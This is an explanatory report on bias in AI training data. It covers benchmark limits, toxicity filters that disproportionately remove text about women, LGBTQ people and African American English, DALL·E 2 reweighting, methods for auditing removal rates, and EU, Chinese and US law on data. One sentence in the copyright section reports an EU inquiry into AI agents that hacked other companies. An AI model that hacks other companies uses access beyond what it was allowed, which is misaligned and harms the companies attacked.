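These results seem to conflict with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training changes little, but the two teams measured different things. Yahia and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, while Demir and colleagues measured answers and decisions. Post-training could alter how a model treats people while leaving its word associations almost unchanged.

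### Do test scores predict unfair decisions?

Most studies find little connection between a model's score on CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet and how fairly it treats people, which limits the benchmarks' usefulness to auditors. Trhlik and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 that found only a limited correlation between scores of this kind and bias in applications, and Cabello and colleagues found none in their comparison.

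The scores are also hard to interpret. Yahia and colleagues found that Pythia, a model with 1 billion parameters, gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in 57.8% of the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs before training and in 58.4% after full training. An untrained model has learned no stereotypes and gives all tokens roughly the same probability, so its score presumably depends on how many tokens each sentence contains. Across all categories, Pythia's score rose from 43.6% to 55.9% with training, so the test does measure something the model learns. But a score of 50% doesn't reliably indicate an absence of bias, and a gender score of 58% alone is almost no evidence of what a model learned from its corpus.

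Multiple-choice bias tests can mislead when a model favours one answer letter. BBQ, for example, asks which of two people failed a class when the text doesn't say. It spreads stereotypical answers evenly across the letters, so a model that always picked "A" would get a bias score near zero. The smaller OLMo 2 models often preferred a particular letter whatever the question.

The strongest models have the opposite problem, scoring so high that the test can hardly distinguish between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, yet in *StereoTales* it and the 22 other models tested each produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations in their stories. Giskard, the company behind most of that study, tests AI systems commercially and so benefits from doubts about standard tests. Demir and colleagues, who have no such interest, saw a similar gap. One of their methods did well on tests with fixed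 answers but much worse when judges read the model's free-form answers, because the model still inserted irrelevant remarks about the person's group.

A decision test such as DiscrimEval is closer to real use, but neither of the two pretraining studies used one. Researchers could test balancing directly by training two large models, one on ordinary text and one on balanced text, giving both the same post-training, and comparing their decisions about applicants who differ only in gender or race.

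## Which people are filtered out along with harmful content?

Filters for toxic or sexual content tend to remove a larger share of material about women and LGBTQ people, and of material written in African American English, than of other material. Developers intend some of this, because pornography and abuse on the web involve some groups more than others. But the filters also delete harmless material, which creates representation bias by making these groups rarer in the corpus. The size of the effect varies greatly between filters.

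### How a filter mistakes identity for harm

C4's blocklist consists largely of sexual terms and ignores context, so it removes sex education as well as pornography. Dodge and colleagues audited the dataset and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed documents mentioning LGBTQ people.

A classifier can learn from its training examples to treat a word for a minority group as a sign of toxicity. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 training comments are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 3% of the toxic comments, because bullies use it as an insult, and in 0.5% of the harmless ones. Of the 750 comments containing "gay", 300 are therefore toxic, or 40%, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier that relies heavily on single words may then flag an announcement of a gay couple's wedding. According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), such correlations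 lead detoxified models to avoid both mentions of minority identities and African American English.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found signs of this in a model trained on heavily filtered text. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the model's passages that Perspective still scored as toxic. Human readers judged most of the highest-scoring passages from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

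### Seven filters compared

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and finds that developers disclose less about filtering than they used to. Ten of the listed models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, came with no description of how the developers dealt with harmful text. Hardly any developers had checked how their filters affect minorities. One exception was *Dolma* (2024), which tested its toxicity classifier on Reddit comments from different countries.

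Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl's August 2024 archive, each with about 103,000 documents. They used software to find the names of people listed in Wikidata and looked up each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

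| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (used for C4) | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Slur list (HateBase) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
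| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The sexual word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it lowered women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The imbalance before filtering was far larger than the filter's effect, although part of it arises because Wikidata covers more men.

The quality filters had the opposite effect. The one based on OpenWebText raised women's share to 24.7%, so a developer who combines it with a toxicity filter could end up with a higher share of women than before. It can't replace the toxicity filter, though, because it kept 69.3% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

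Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. This is partly the intended result of a filter aimed at pornography. The men removed had occupations very similar to those of men in the samples overall. The method only finds people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat everyone else.

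### Sentences about transgender people and Central Americans

In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues also looked for words that name a gender or nationality. They compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The table shows the percentage of sentences each flagged. Cisgender people are those who are not transgender.

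| Filter or guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

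According to the paper's description of its method, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they show which filter did the flagging, not how often the filters remove a group's sentences from the corpus.

Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list accounts for 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. The word list's share of flagged sentences is higher for the first group (80%, compared with 50%), but it removes about six times as many sentences about the second.

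The figures also don't fit the paper's description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but for cisgender people they add up to only 77%. The rates almost certainly don't apply to ordinary web text, since the same sexual word list removed less than 5% of mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples from the same archive. The difference between 76.8% and 48.5% suggests that sexual vocabulary is common in the flagged sentences about transgender people, but it doesn't show how much text about them a developer would lose.

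The rates for Central Americans are even more extreme. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of these sentences, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the slur list flagged only 0.2%. Such uniform results could come from the same advertisement or pornographic text appearing on many pages. The paper doesn't report how many documents the sentences came from or whether duplicates were removed, and its confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent. Until someone checks for repeated text, these figures are poor evidence of how filters treat Central Americans in general.

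The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, which is firmer evidence that filters remove harmless text. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen in a story as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. But only two people, both linguistics undergraduates, judged the 500 sentences. The paper doesn't break down their verdicts by group, so the results don't establish whether the filters make more mistakes about minorities.

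### Text in African American English

C4 is available both with and without its blocklist applied, so researchers can count what the list removed. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a program to find documents in African American English. It found 447,032 in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

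The program makes many mistakes, however. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. As its makers intended, the blocklist also removed many texts that the speakers considered inappropriate for a language model.

Newer filters show a similar tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them gave lower average scores to web text in African American English than to text in the English typical of white Americans. These averages don't show how many documents a developer would lose at a particular cutoff.

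Welbl and colleagues tested whether such losses affect the model. They filtered C4 with Perspective at several levels of strictness and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting versions. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. Without this filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets by white Americans, and more for text about Hispanic Americans than about any other ethnic group tested.

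Part of this damage may come from having less text. The researchers did not compare the filtered models with one trained on an equally small random sample of C4, so their results don't separate the effect of having less text from the effect of removing particular text.

### How OpenAI rebalanced DALL·E 2

Image filters can also remove some groups more than others. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. For the prompt "a ceo", an earlier generator trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men, while the version trained on unfiltered data produced more images of women.

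OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased. Classifier bias is plausible, since *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found gender bias in three classifiers tested on artworks.

The remedy was reweighting, which OpenAI explains with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Counting every remaining dog twice during training restores the balance.

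For real images, OpenAI trained a second classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each picture the weight

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier assigns "unfiltered" a probability of 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture instead of learning the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values.

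Reweighting only undoes the imbalance that the filter adds. If the original captions mentioned too few women, the reweighted ones do too. It also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely, which matters because filtering out images of children also damaged models' ability to draw playgrounds.

### Is the loss acceptable?

Developers often knowingly remove some harmless content. OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of the DALL·E 2 dataset, although most of those images were harmless. The company reasoned that it could teach a model more later through fine-tuning, but would struggle to make it forget. Anthropic chose the cutoff for its weapons filter to balance safety against usefulness, and saw no significant drop on general tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models, used a deliberately broad blocklist that flagged 9.3% of its pretraining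 data. Its models did about as well as others on general tests, though the paper describes such a crude filter as unsuitable for commercial use.

Good scores on general tests are weak evidence that filtering has not made a model worse for any group. Deas and colleagues point out that standard language tests are unlikely to contain African American English, so a model could get much worse at it without its scores falling. OpenAI's argument also depends on developers being able to find suitable material to add later. That may be difficult for African American English, because transcripts of natural speech are scarce online.

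Better filters can reduce the loss. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the most serious kinds, partly to reduce the bias against generating women (OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*). In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, Perspective removed nearly the same share of every group, but this may be because it removed so little. It flagged only 459 sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649.

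Changing the cutoff doesn't always help. *Dolma* reports that its classifier often scores comments close to 0 or 1, so any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9 has much the same effect. Removing single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medical terms, preserves more of the surrounding text, but they didn't test it on text about groups of people. A token filter that mistakes "gay" for an insult might delete the word that names the group.

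How much harmless content a filter can acceptably remove depends on the reason for filtering. With suspected CSAM, losing some harmless pictures is acceptable because it avoids holding illegal ones. Toxic text is often lawful to hold, and developers remove it to make the model behave better. If the filter leaves the model less able to understand some of its users, it works against that purpose.

### Comparing removal rates

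A developer can detect the problem by counting each group's documents before and after filtering. Hong, Kohno and colleagues did this in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) for a filter that keeps images whose captions fit them well. They used face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures that each showed one person, and counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. A filter can therefore widen a gap between groups even if it doesn't target harmful content.

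Removal rates alone don't show whether a filter is making mistakes, because one group may actually appear in harmful text more often than others. To find mistakes, people also have to read a random sample of what the filter removed. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Documents removed | 10,000 | 3,000 |
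| Removal rate | 10% | 30% |
| Share of removed documents that readers judge harmless | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful documents removed, as a share of the group's total | 5% | 6% |
| Harmless documents removed, as a share of the group's total | 5% | 24% |

The filter removes group B's documents three times as often as group A's. Harmful text accounts for one percentage point of the 20-point gap, and harmless documents removed by mistake account for the other 19. If the readers had found that 90% of group B's removed documents were harmful, the same removal rates would mostly reflect a real difference in how much of each group's text is harmful.

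Reading 200 removed documents per group would give the share of harmless ones to within about seven percentage points. The developer should remove duplicates first, so that one repeated page can't dominate the result, and the readers should include people who know the group's language. The developer has to do the count before discarding the unfiltered text.

In this example, giving each of group B's remaining documents a weight of 1.29 (0.9 / 0.7) would restore group B's original size relative to group A. But the model would still not be trained on the 2,400 harmless documents that the filter deleted. To get those back, the developer has to correct the filter and run it again on the original text.

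## What do laws already require?

Most laws that affect training data either forbid people to hold certain material or require developers to publish information about their data. A few regulate what a finished model produces. None of the main rules in the European Union, China, Britain or the United States requires the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can serve many uses) to measure representation or association bias in its training data. The EU has passed a related requirement for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but has postponed it until at least December 2027.

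| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal bans on CSAM | In force in most countries | Possession |
| US PROACTIV AI Data Act | Proposed | Voluntary screening for CSAM |
| EU summary of training content | In force, but older models have until August 2027 | Documentation |
| California's AB 2013 | Took effect in January 2026 | Documentation |
| EU data rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Quality of the data, including bias |
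| China's generative AI standard | In effect since November 2025, formally "recommended" | Content of the data, documentation and model behaviour |
| EU ban on systems that generate CSAM | In force since 2 December 2026 | Model behaviour |
| Data protection and copyright law | In force | How developers obtain and use data |

### Possession, even for testing

The law is strictest on CSAM and allows only narrow exceptions to the ban on possession. In the United States, for instance, a person who finds one or two abuse images has a defence if they promptly destroy or report them. That defence would not cover someone who discovered that they had downloaded thousands with LAION-5B.

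The same laws make models harder to test. A developer who prompts an image generator to see whether it can produce abuse images may create illegal material, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce abuse images. The scheme is for testing models, so it would be less useful to developers who want to inspect training data.

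The EU largely leaves it to member states to decide whether testers may make an AI system produce unlawful material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the amendment, testers may have legitimate reasons to produce such material, provided that national law gives them a defence.

American law also gives developers a reason not to check their training data for CSAM, because a company that reports finding it faces questions about how long it held the files. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill in the US Senate, is meant to change this. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write voluntary guidance on screening training data for CSAM, and would limit the liability of developers who follow that guidance.

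### What developers have to publish

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who releases a general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content. The duty covers open-weight models and every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form that developers must use. Much of the information it requires is very general. Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Olmo team's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens fall in the same range as a corpus 5,000 times smaller. Developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, so readers can't work out how much weight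 each one had.

Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type (such as text or images) that they used. They can describe smaller ones in general terms. For example, a developer who trained on NudeNet's 700,000 images would have to name the dataset only if they used fewer than about 23 million public images in total, and many image generators train on far more.

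Developers must list the top 10% of web domains, by amount of content, from the pages they crawled themselves. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who relies on its archives can name the archives without listing any domains.

The form also has a section on illegal content, where developers give a general description of measures such as blocklists and classifiers. These measures are listed as "advisable" if the data are likely to include illegal material. Developers don't have to state in the form how much they found or removed, or how often their tools make mistakes. One sentence could therefore be enough for a company that compared every image with several hash lists, and also for one that ran a short word list.

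The form requires even less information about bias. Developers have to describe the languages in their data, but they have to mention demographic characteristics only if the information is relevant and readily available. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data are. A list of datasets and languages can help with this, but it doesn't show how the text portrays people.

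#### Compliance so far

Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the search.

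The number of public summaries rose quickly around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab believed should have one.

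The quality of the summaries has improved less. The tracker has graded 64 of them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The best came from smaller European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. These grades are the lab's own, not legal findings, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary.

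In August, the lab reported that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled, although developers are asked to list them on the form. Most developers named Common Crawl without stating which archives they had used, so nobody could check those archives for a particular page. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it used them for the model in question. The summary for xAI's chatbot Grok did not mention removing CSAM, so the public cannot tell from it whether xAI did.

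#### What the Commission can do

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The tracker cites a press report that the office is looking into the summaries.

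The AI Office can demand a complete summary of a model's training data, but the European Commission has ruled out checking whether a model was trained on individual works. Copyright owners have to investigate that themselves. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which concerns AI agents that hacked other companies, not training data.

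Unlike the summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to respect robots.txt files and paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. For the most powerful models, another chapter lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard. Developers can use the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do.

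#### California's version

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires similar disclosure. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must publish a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of items, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. They must also explain how they cleaned the data and why.

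California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. A developer that filtered out toxic text or abuse images would have to mention it in the summary, but the law doesn't require filtering or a bias audit. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

### Checking data for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act is the closest thing in EU law to a mandatory bias audit of training data. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

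The article partly settles which reference population an auditor should use. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. For a tool that screens job applicants in Belgium, the relevant population is therefore closer to Belgian job applicants than to internet users. But the article gives no numerical threshold, and the technical standards that were supposed to provide such details are late.

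That delay is one reason the European Union postponed these rules in July 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

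Article 10 applies to the high-risk system, not directly to the general-purpose model it may be built on. A company that fine-tunes a language model to screen applicants can examine its own fine-tuning data, but usually not the pretraining corpus. The act requires the model's supplier to give the company the information and technical access it needs to comply. It doesn't specify whether this includes information about bias in the corpus, so the company and the supplier will have to negotiate that.

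#### Sensitive data for a bias check

Auditors often have to label people by ethnicity or religion to find out how a dataset treats ethnic or religious groups. EU data protection law generally forbids using this data without a specific justification. Sex is not on the law's list of specially protected categories, so comparing women with men is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

The AI Act's exception allowing the use of sensitive data for bias audits originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a, which has applied since 27 July 2026, and extended it to developers of other systems and models, including general-purpose ones, and to organisations that use AI. Under Article 4a, the extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

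Auditors may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They have to replace names and other direct identifiers, control access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 that such data still be used only when strictly necessary. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

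The article prohibits other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, which could hinder independent audits. A developer's own staff can label people by ethnicity and count them, but on a literal reading they can't give the labels to an outside auditor to check the count. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to repeat an audit later. Regulators may find a workable interpretation, such as treating an auditor under contract as part of the developer's operation, but the article doesn't provide one.

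Colorado passed a similar law in 2024. As enacted, it requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to tell their customers how they examined their data sources for possible bias. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, while the governor and technology companies pressed for a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not match what developers in Colorado now have to do.

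### China's numerical limits

China has gone further than the EU or the United States in setting numerical requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It succeeded a 2024 technical document from SAC/TC260 with almost the same title.

The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the new standard as "recommended", so a developer doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But the standard is meant to support the compulsory registration of public AI services that can influence opinion, so a company that wants to register its chatbot has a strong reason to follow it. It is unclear how closely companies do so, according to *Translation Snapshot*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

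Developers must randomly sample each data source before collecting from it, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, they must test the data again against the same limit. They must then filter all the data before training, and the standard suggests two tests for assessing the result.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required pass rate | Failures allowed in a billion items |
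|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% | 40 million |
| Keyword lists, classifiers and similar tools | 10% of the data | 98% | 20 million |

A corpus has to pass both tests, but their limits are not directly comparable because the tools miss some bad items and flag some harmless ones. A corpus of a billion documents could still pass while containing tens of millions that the standard defines as illegal or unhealthy. Passing doesn't make those documents lawful to hold or publish.

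Random sampling adds some uncertainty. A corpus passes the first test if readers reject no more than 160 of 4,000 items, or 4%. If 4.2% of the corpus were bad, it would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

Like any small random sample, the test is also very unlikely to find rare material. If suspected abuse images were as common as Stanford found them to be in LAION-5B, a sample of 4,000 images would have about a 1 in 450 chance of including at least one. Such an image would count the same towards the pass rate as a sentence that insults people from a certain region.

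The 5% rule also leaves developers some freedom because a "source" can be a single website or an entire public dataset. The rule excludes the worst websites if each one counts as a source, but a whole web crawl counted as one source can pass if it has enough good pages to keep the bad ones under 5%. The choice of tool matters at least as much. In Elazar and colleagues' audit, a classifier flagged 5.75% of C4 as toxic and a word list flagged 0.01%, so the same dataset would have failed one check and passed the other. China's definition covers more than toxic text, but the result still depends on the tool.

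Nine of that definition's 29 categories concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. An assessor counts discriminatory items, so a corpus that hardly mentions women could pass with a perfect score. The standard requires several sources for each language and type of data, which may make a corpus more varied, but it sets no target for any group of people.

Other categories cover political speech, including content that harms "the national image". CSET says a draft of the companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, also treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. A 96% pass rate in China therefore doesn't measure how harmful a corpus is elsewhere. Filtering to reach that rate may also bias the corpus by removing one side of political arguments.

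The standard's rules on records are easier to apply in other countries. Developers have to keep evidence of where they collected each item, respect robots.txt files, and refuse purchased data if the seller can't document its source and quality. An assessor checks for collection records on at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself. Developers also need people's consent before using their personal information, which is difficult for data from the open web because a developer can rarely ask everyone mentioned on a page.

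China also regulates model behaviour, and a developer has to pass its tests however clean the training corpus is. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers have to be free of the listed risks, and the test set has to contain at least 2,000 questions. The developer also has to use a separate set of at least 500 questions to check that the model doesn't refuse legitimate ones, including questions about gender, ethnicity and religion.

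### The EU's ban on systems that generate CSAM

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies from selling or releasing AI systems that generate CSAM, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Breaches of the AI Act's prohibitions can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

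The law's introduction lists data cleaning as one of several possible safeguards, alongside training a model to refuse, checking its output and detecting abuse by users. Developers don't have to use any particular one, but their measures must reliably prevent the images, taking into account foreseeable misuse.

Cleaning the training data alone would probably not meet that standard. A result that a persistent user can get in a dozen attempts, as in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, looks foreseeable and reproducible. But a company that did little to clean its data might comply if its other safeguards worked well enough, although it could still be guilty of possessing illegal images.

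The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models. It covers images that users can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification" of the system. Fine-tuning a downloaded model to restore a missing concept modifies it, but it is debatable whether that modification is significant, since fine-tuning has become cheap and easy. Under the law, what a developer can reasonably do to correct misuse also depends on how the model is distributed. Courts or regulators will have to decide how far a model's distribution excuses its developer from correcting misuse.

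### When the data were unlawful

Laws differ on what happens to a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. An authority can order the developer to delete the data, pay compensation or, in some cases, delete the model.

#### Personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered in Opinion 28/2024 how unlawful training affects later use of a model. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the breach can make later use unlawful too. Another company that uses the model should check whether the developer broke the law. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't by itself make later use unlawful.

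A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data from it or obtaining that data through ordinary questions. The extraction tests researchers use to measure memorisation can therefore serve as legal evidence. A developer who deduplicated the corpus and tested the finished model would have a better case that the model is anonymous than one who only claimed to have removed names.

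The opinion also lists possible penalties. Authorities can fine the developer, restrict the use of the model, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset. If those measures are not enough, they can order it to delete the model.

American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, and the face recognition programs it developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete programs built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

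Those companies could replace their programs at moderate cost. Deleting a large general-purpose model would be a much harsher penalty, because the developer would have to withdraw a product that many other companies may use and repeat the training. Regulators may therefore prefer to fine the developer or order it to clean the data for its next model, but neither would remove the data's influence from the current one.

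#### Copyright

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California considered training on books separately from acquiring them. He ruled in June 2025 that training models on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, and therefore lawful, but that downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them as a permanent library was not.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, to settle the claims over the pirated copies. The company also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to delete any model. The case gives developers a strong financial reason to record where their books came from, even though a model might learn much the same from a bought copy.

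The law on training itself remains unsettled. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. He stressed that the authors had not presented good evidence that the models harmed the market for their books, and suggested that copyright owners could often win with better evidence.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of German songs, and that the memorised text was itself a copy under copyright law. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the model does not store them.

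The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts produced the lyrics, whereas in the London case Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. Both were first-instance rulings. If courts follow the Munich reasoning, a developer will have to prevent memorisation as well as obtain its data lawfully. If they follow the London reasoning, where the developer copies and stores the data will matter more.

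Building a dataset of pictures can also be lawful even when selling those pictures would not be. A German photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his photographs while building its dataset. The regional court in Hamburg dismissed the case in 2024 because German law allows copying for scientific research, and a higher court rejected his appeal in December 2025. The rulings concerned LAION's own copying, so they don't settle whether a company may use the dataset to train a commercial model.

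#### The lawsuit against xAI

A lawsuit filed in a US federal court on 26 August 2026 alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. It appears to be the first publicly known case of its kind, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). The plaintiff, a survivor of childhood abuse suing as Jane Doe, also wants to represent other victims. She alleges that Grok's training data included images of her abuse and that Grok has since generated new sexual images of her.

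No court has ruled on these allegations. They may be hard to prove from Grok's output alone, because the model may have combined lawful pictures into an unlawful one, or a user may have supplied a photograph of the person. xAI's data would provide stronger evidence, for example if the file's hash appeared in its records.

The complaint also alleges that abuse images that Grok generated and users posted could enter its next training set, because xAI's terms allow the company by default to train on public posts from the social network X and on Grok's own output. Hash lists would miss these images because they would be new.

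She is asking for compensation and a court order that would bar xAI from generating, possessing or transporting such material and require it to destroy what Grok has already created. xAI would have to find and delete files to comply with the ban on possession, and change the model or its safeguards to stop Grok from generating the images.

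## How could buyers and regulators check a corpus they cannot see?

Most companies that use AI pay for access to a model whose pretraining data the developer keeps secret. They can ask the developer for evidence, but it usually leaves doubt about what the corpus contains or whether the developer trained the model on it. Buyers can check their own data much more thoroughly, and they can test the finished model without seeing any training data.

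### What a buyer can inspect

A customer-service chatbot may depend on the supplier's training corpus, past conversations that the buyer used for fine-tuning, and help pages. Software searches the help pages and copies relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers.

A fine-tuning dataset is often small enough for people to read in full, and the buyer usually knows where the records came from and whether it may use them.

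Help pages are the easiest to fix, because the model can't look up an offensive page once the buyer has deleted it. But staff keep adding and editing help pages, so an audit of them soon goes out of date.

Neither check covers pretraining data. A buyer who also wants to inspect that data can choose a model like Olmo 3, whose developers publish their corpus, but may have to accept a less capable model.

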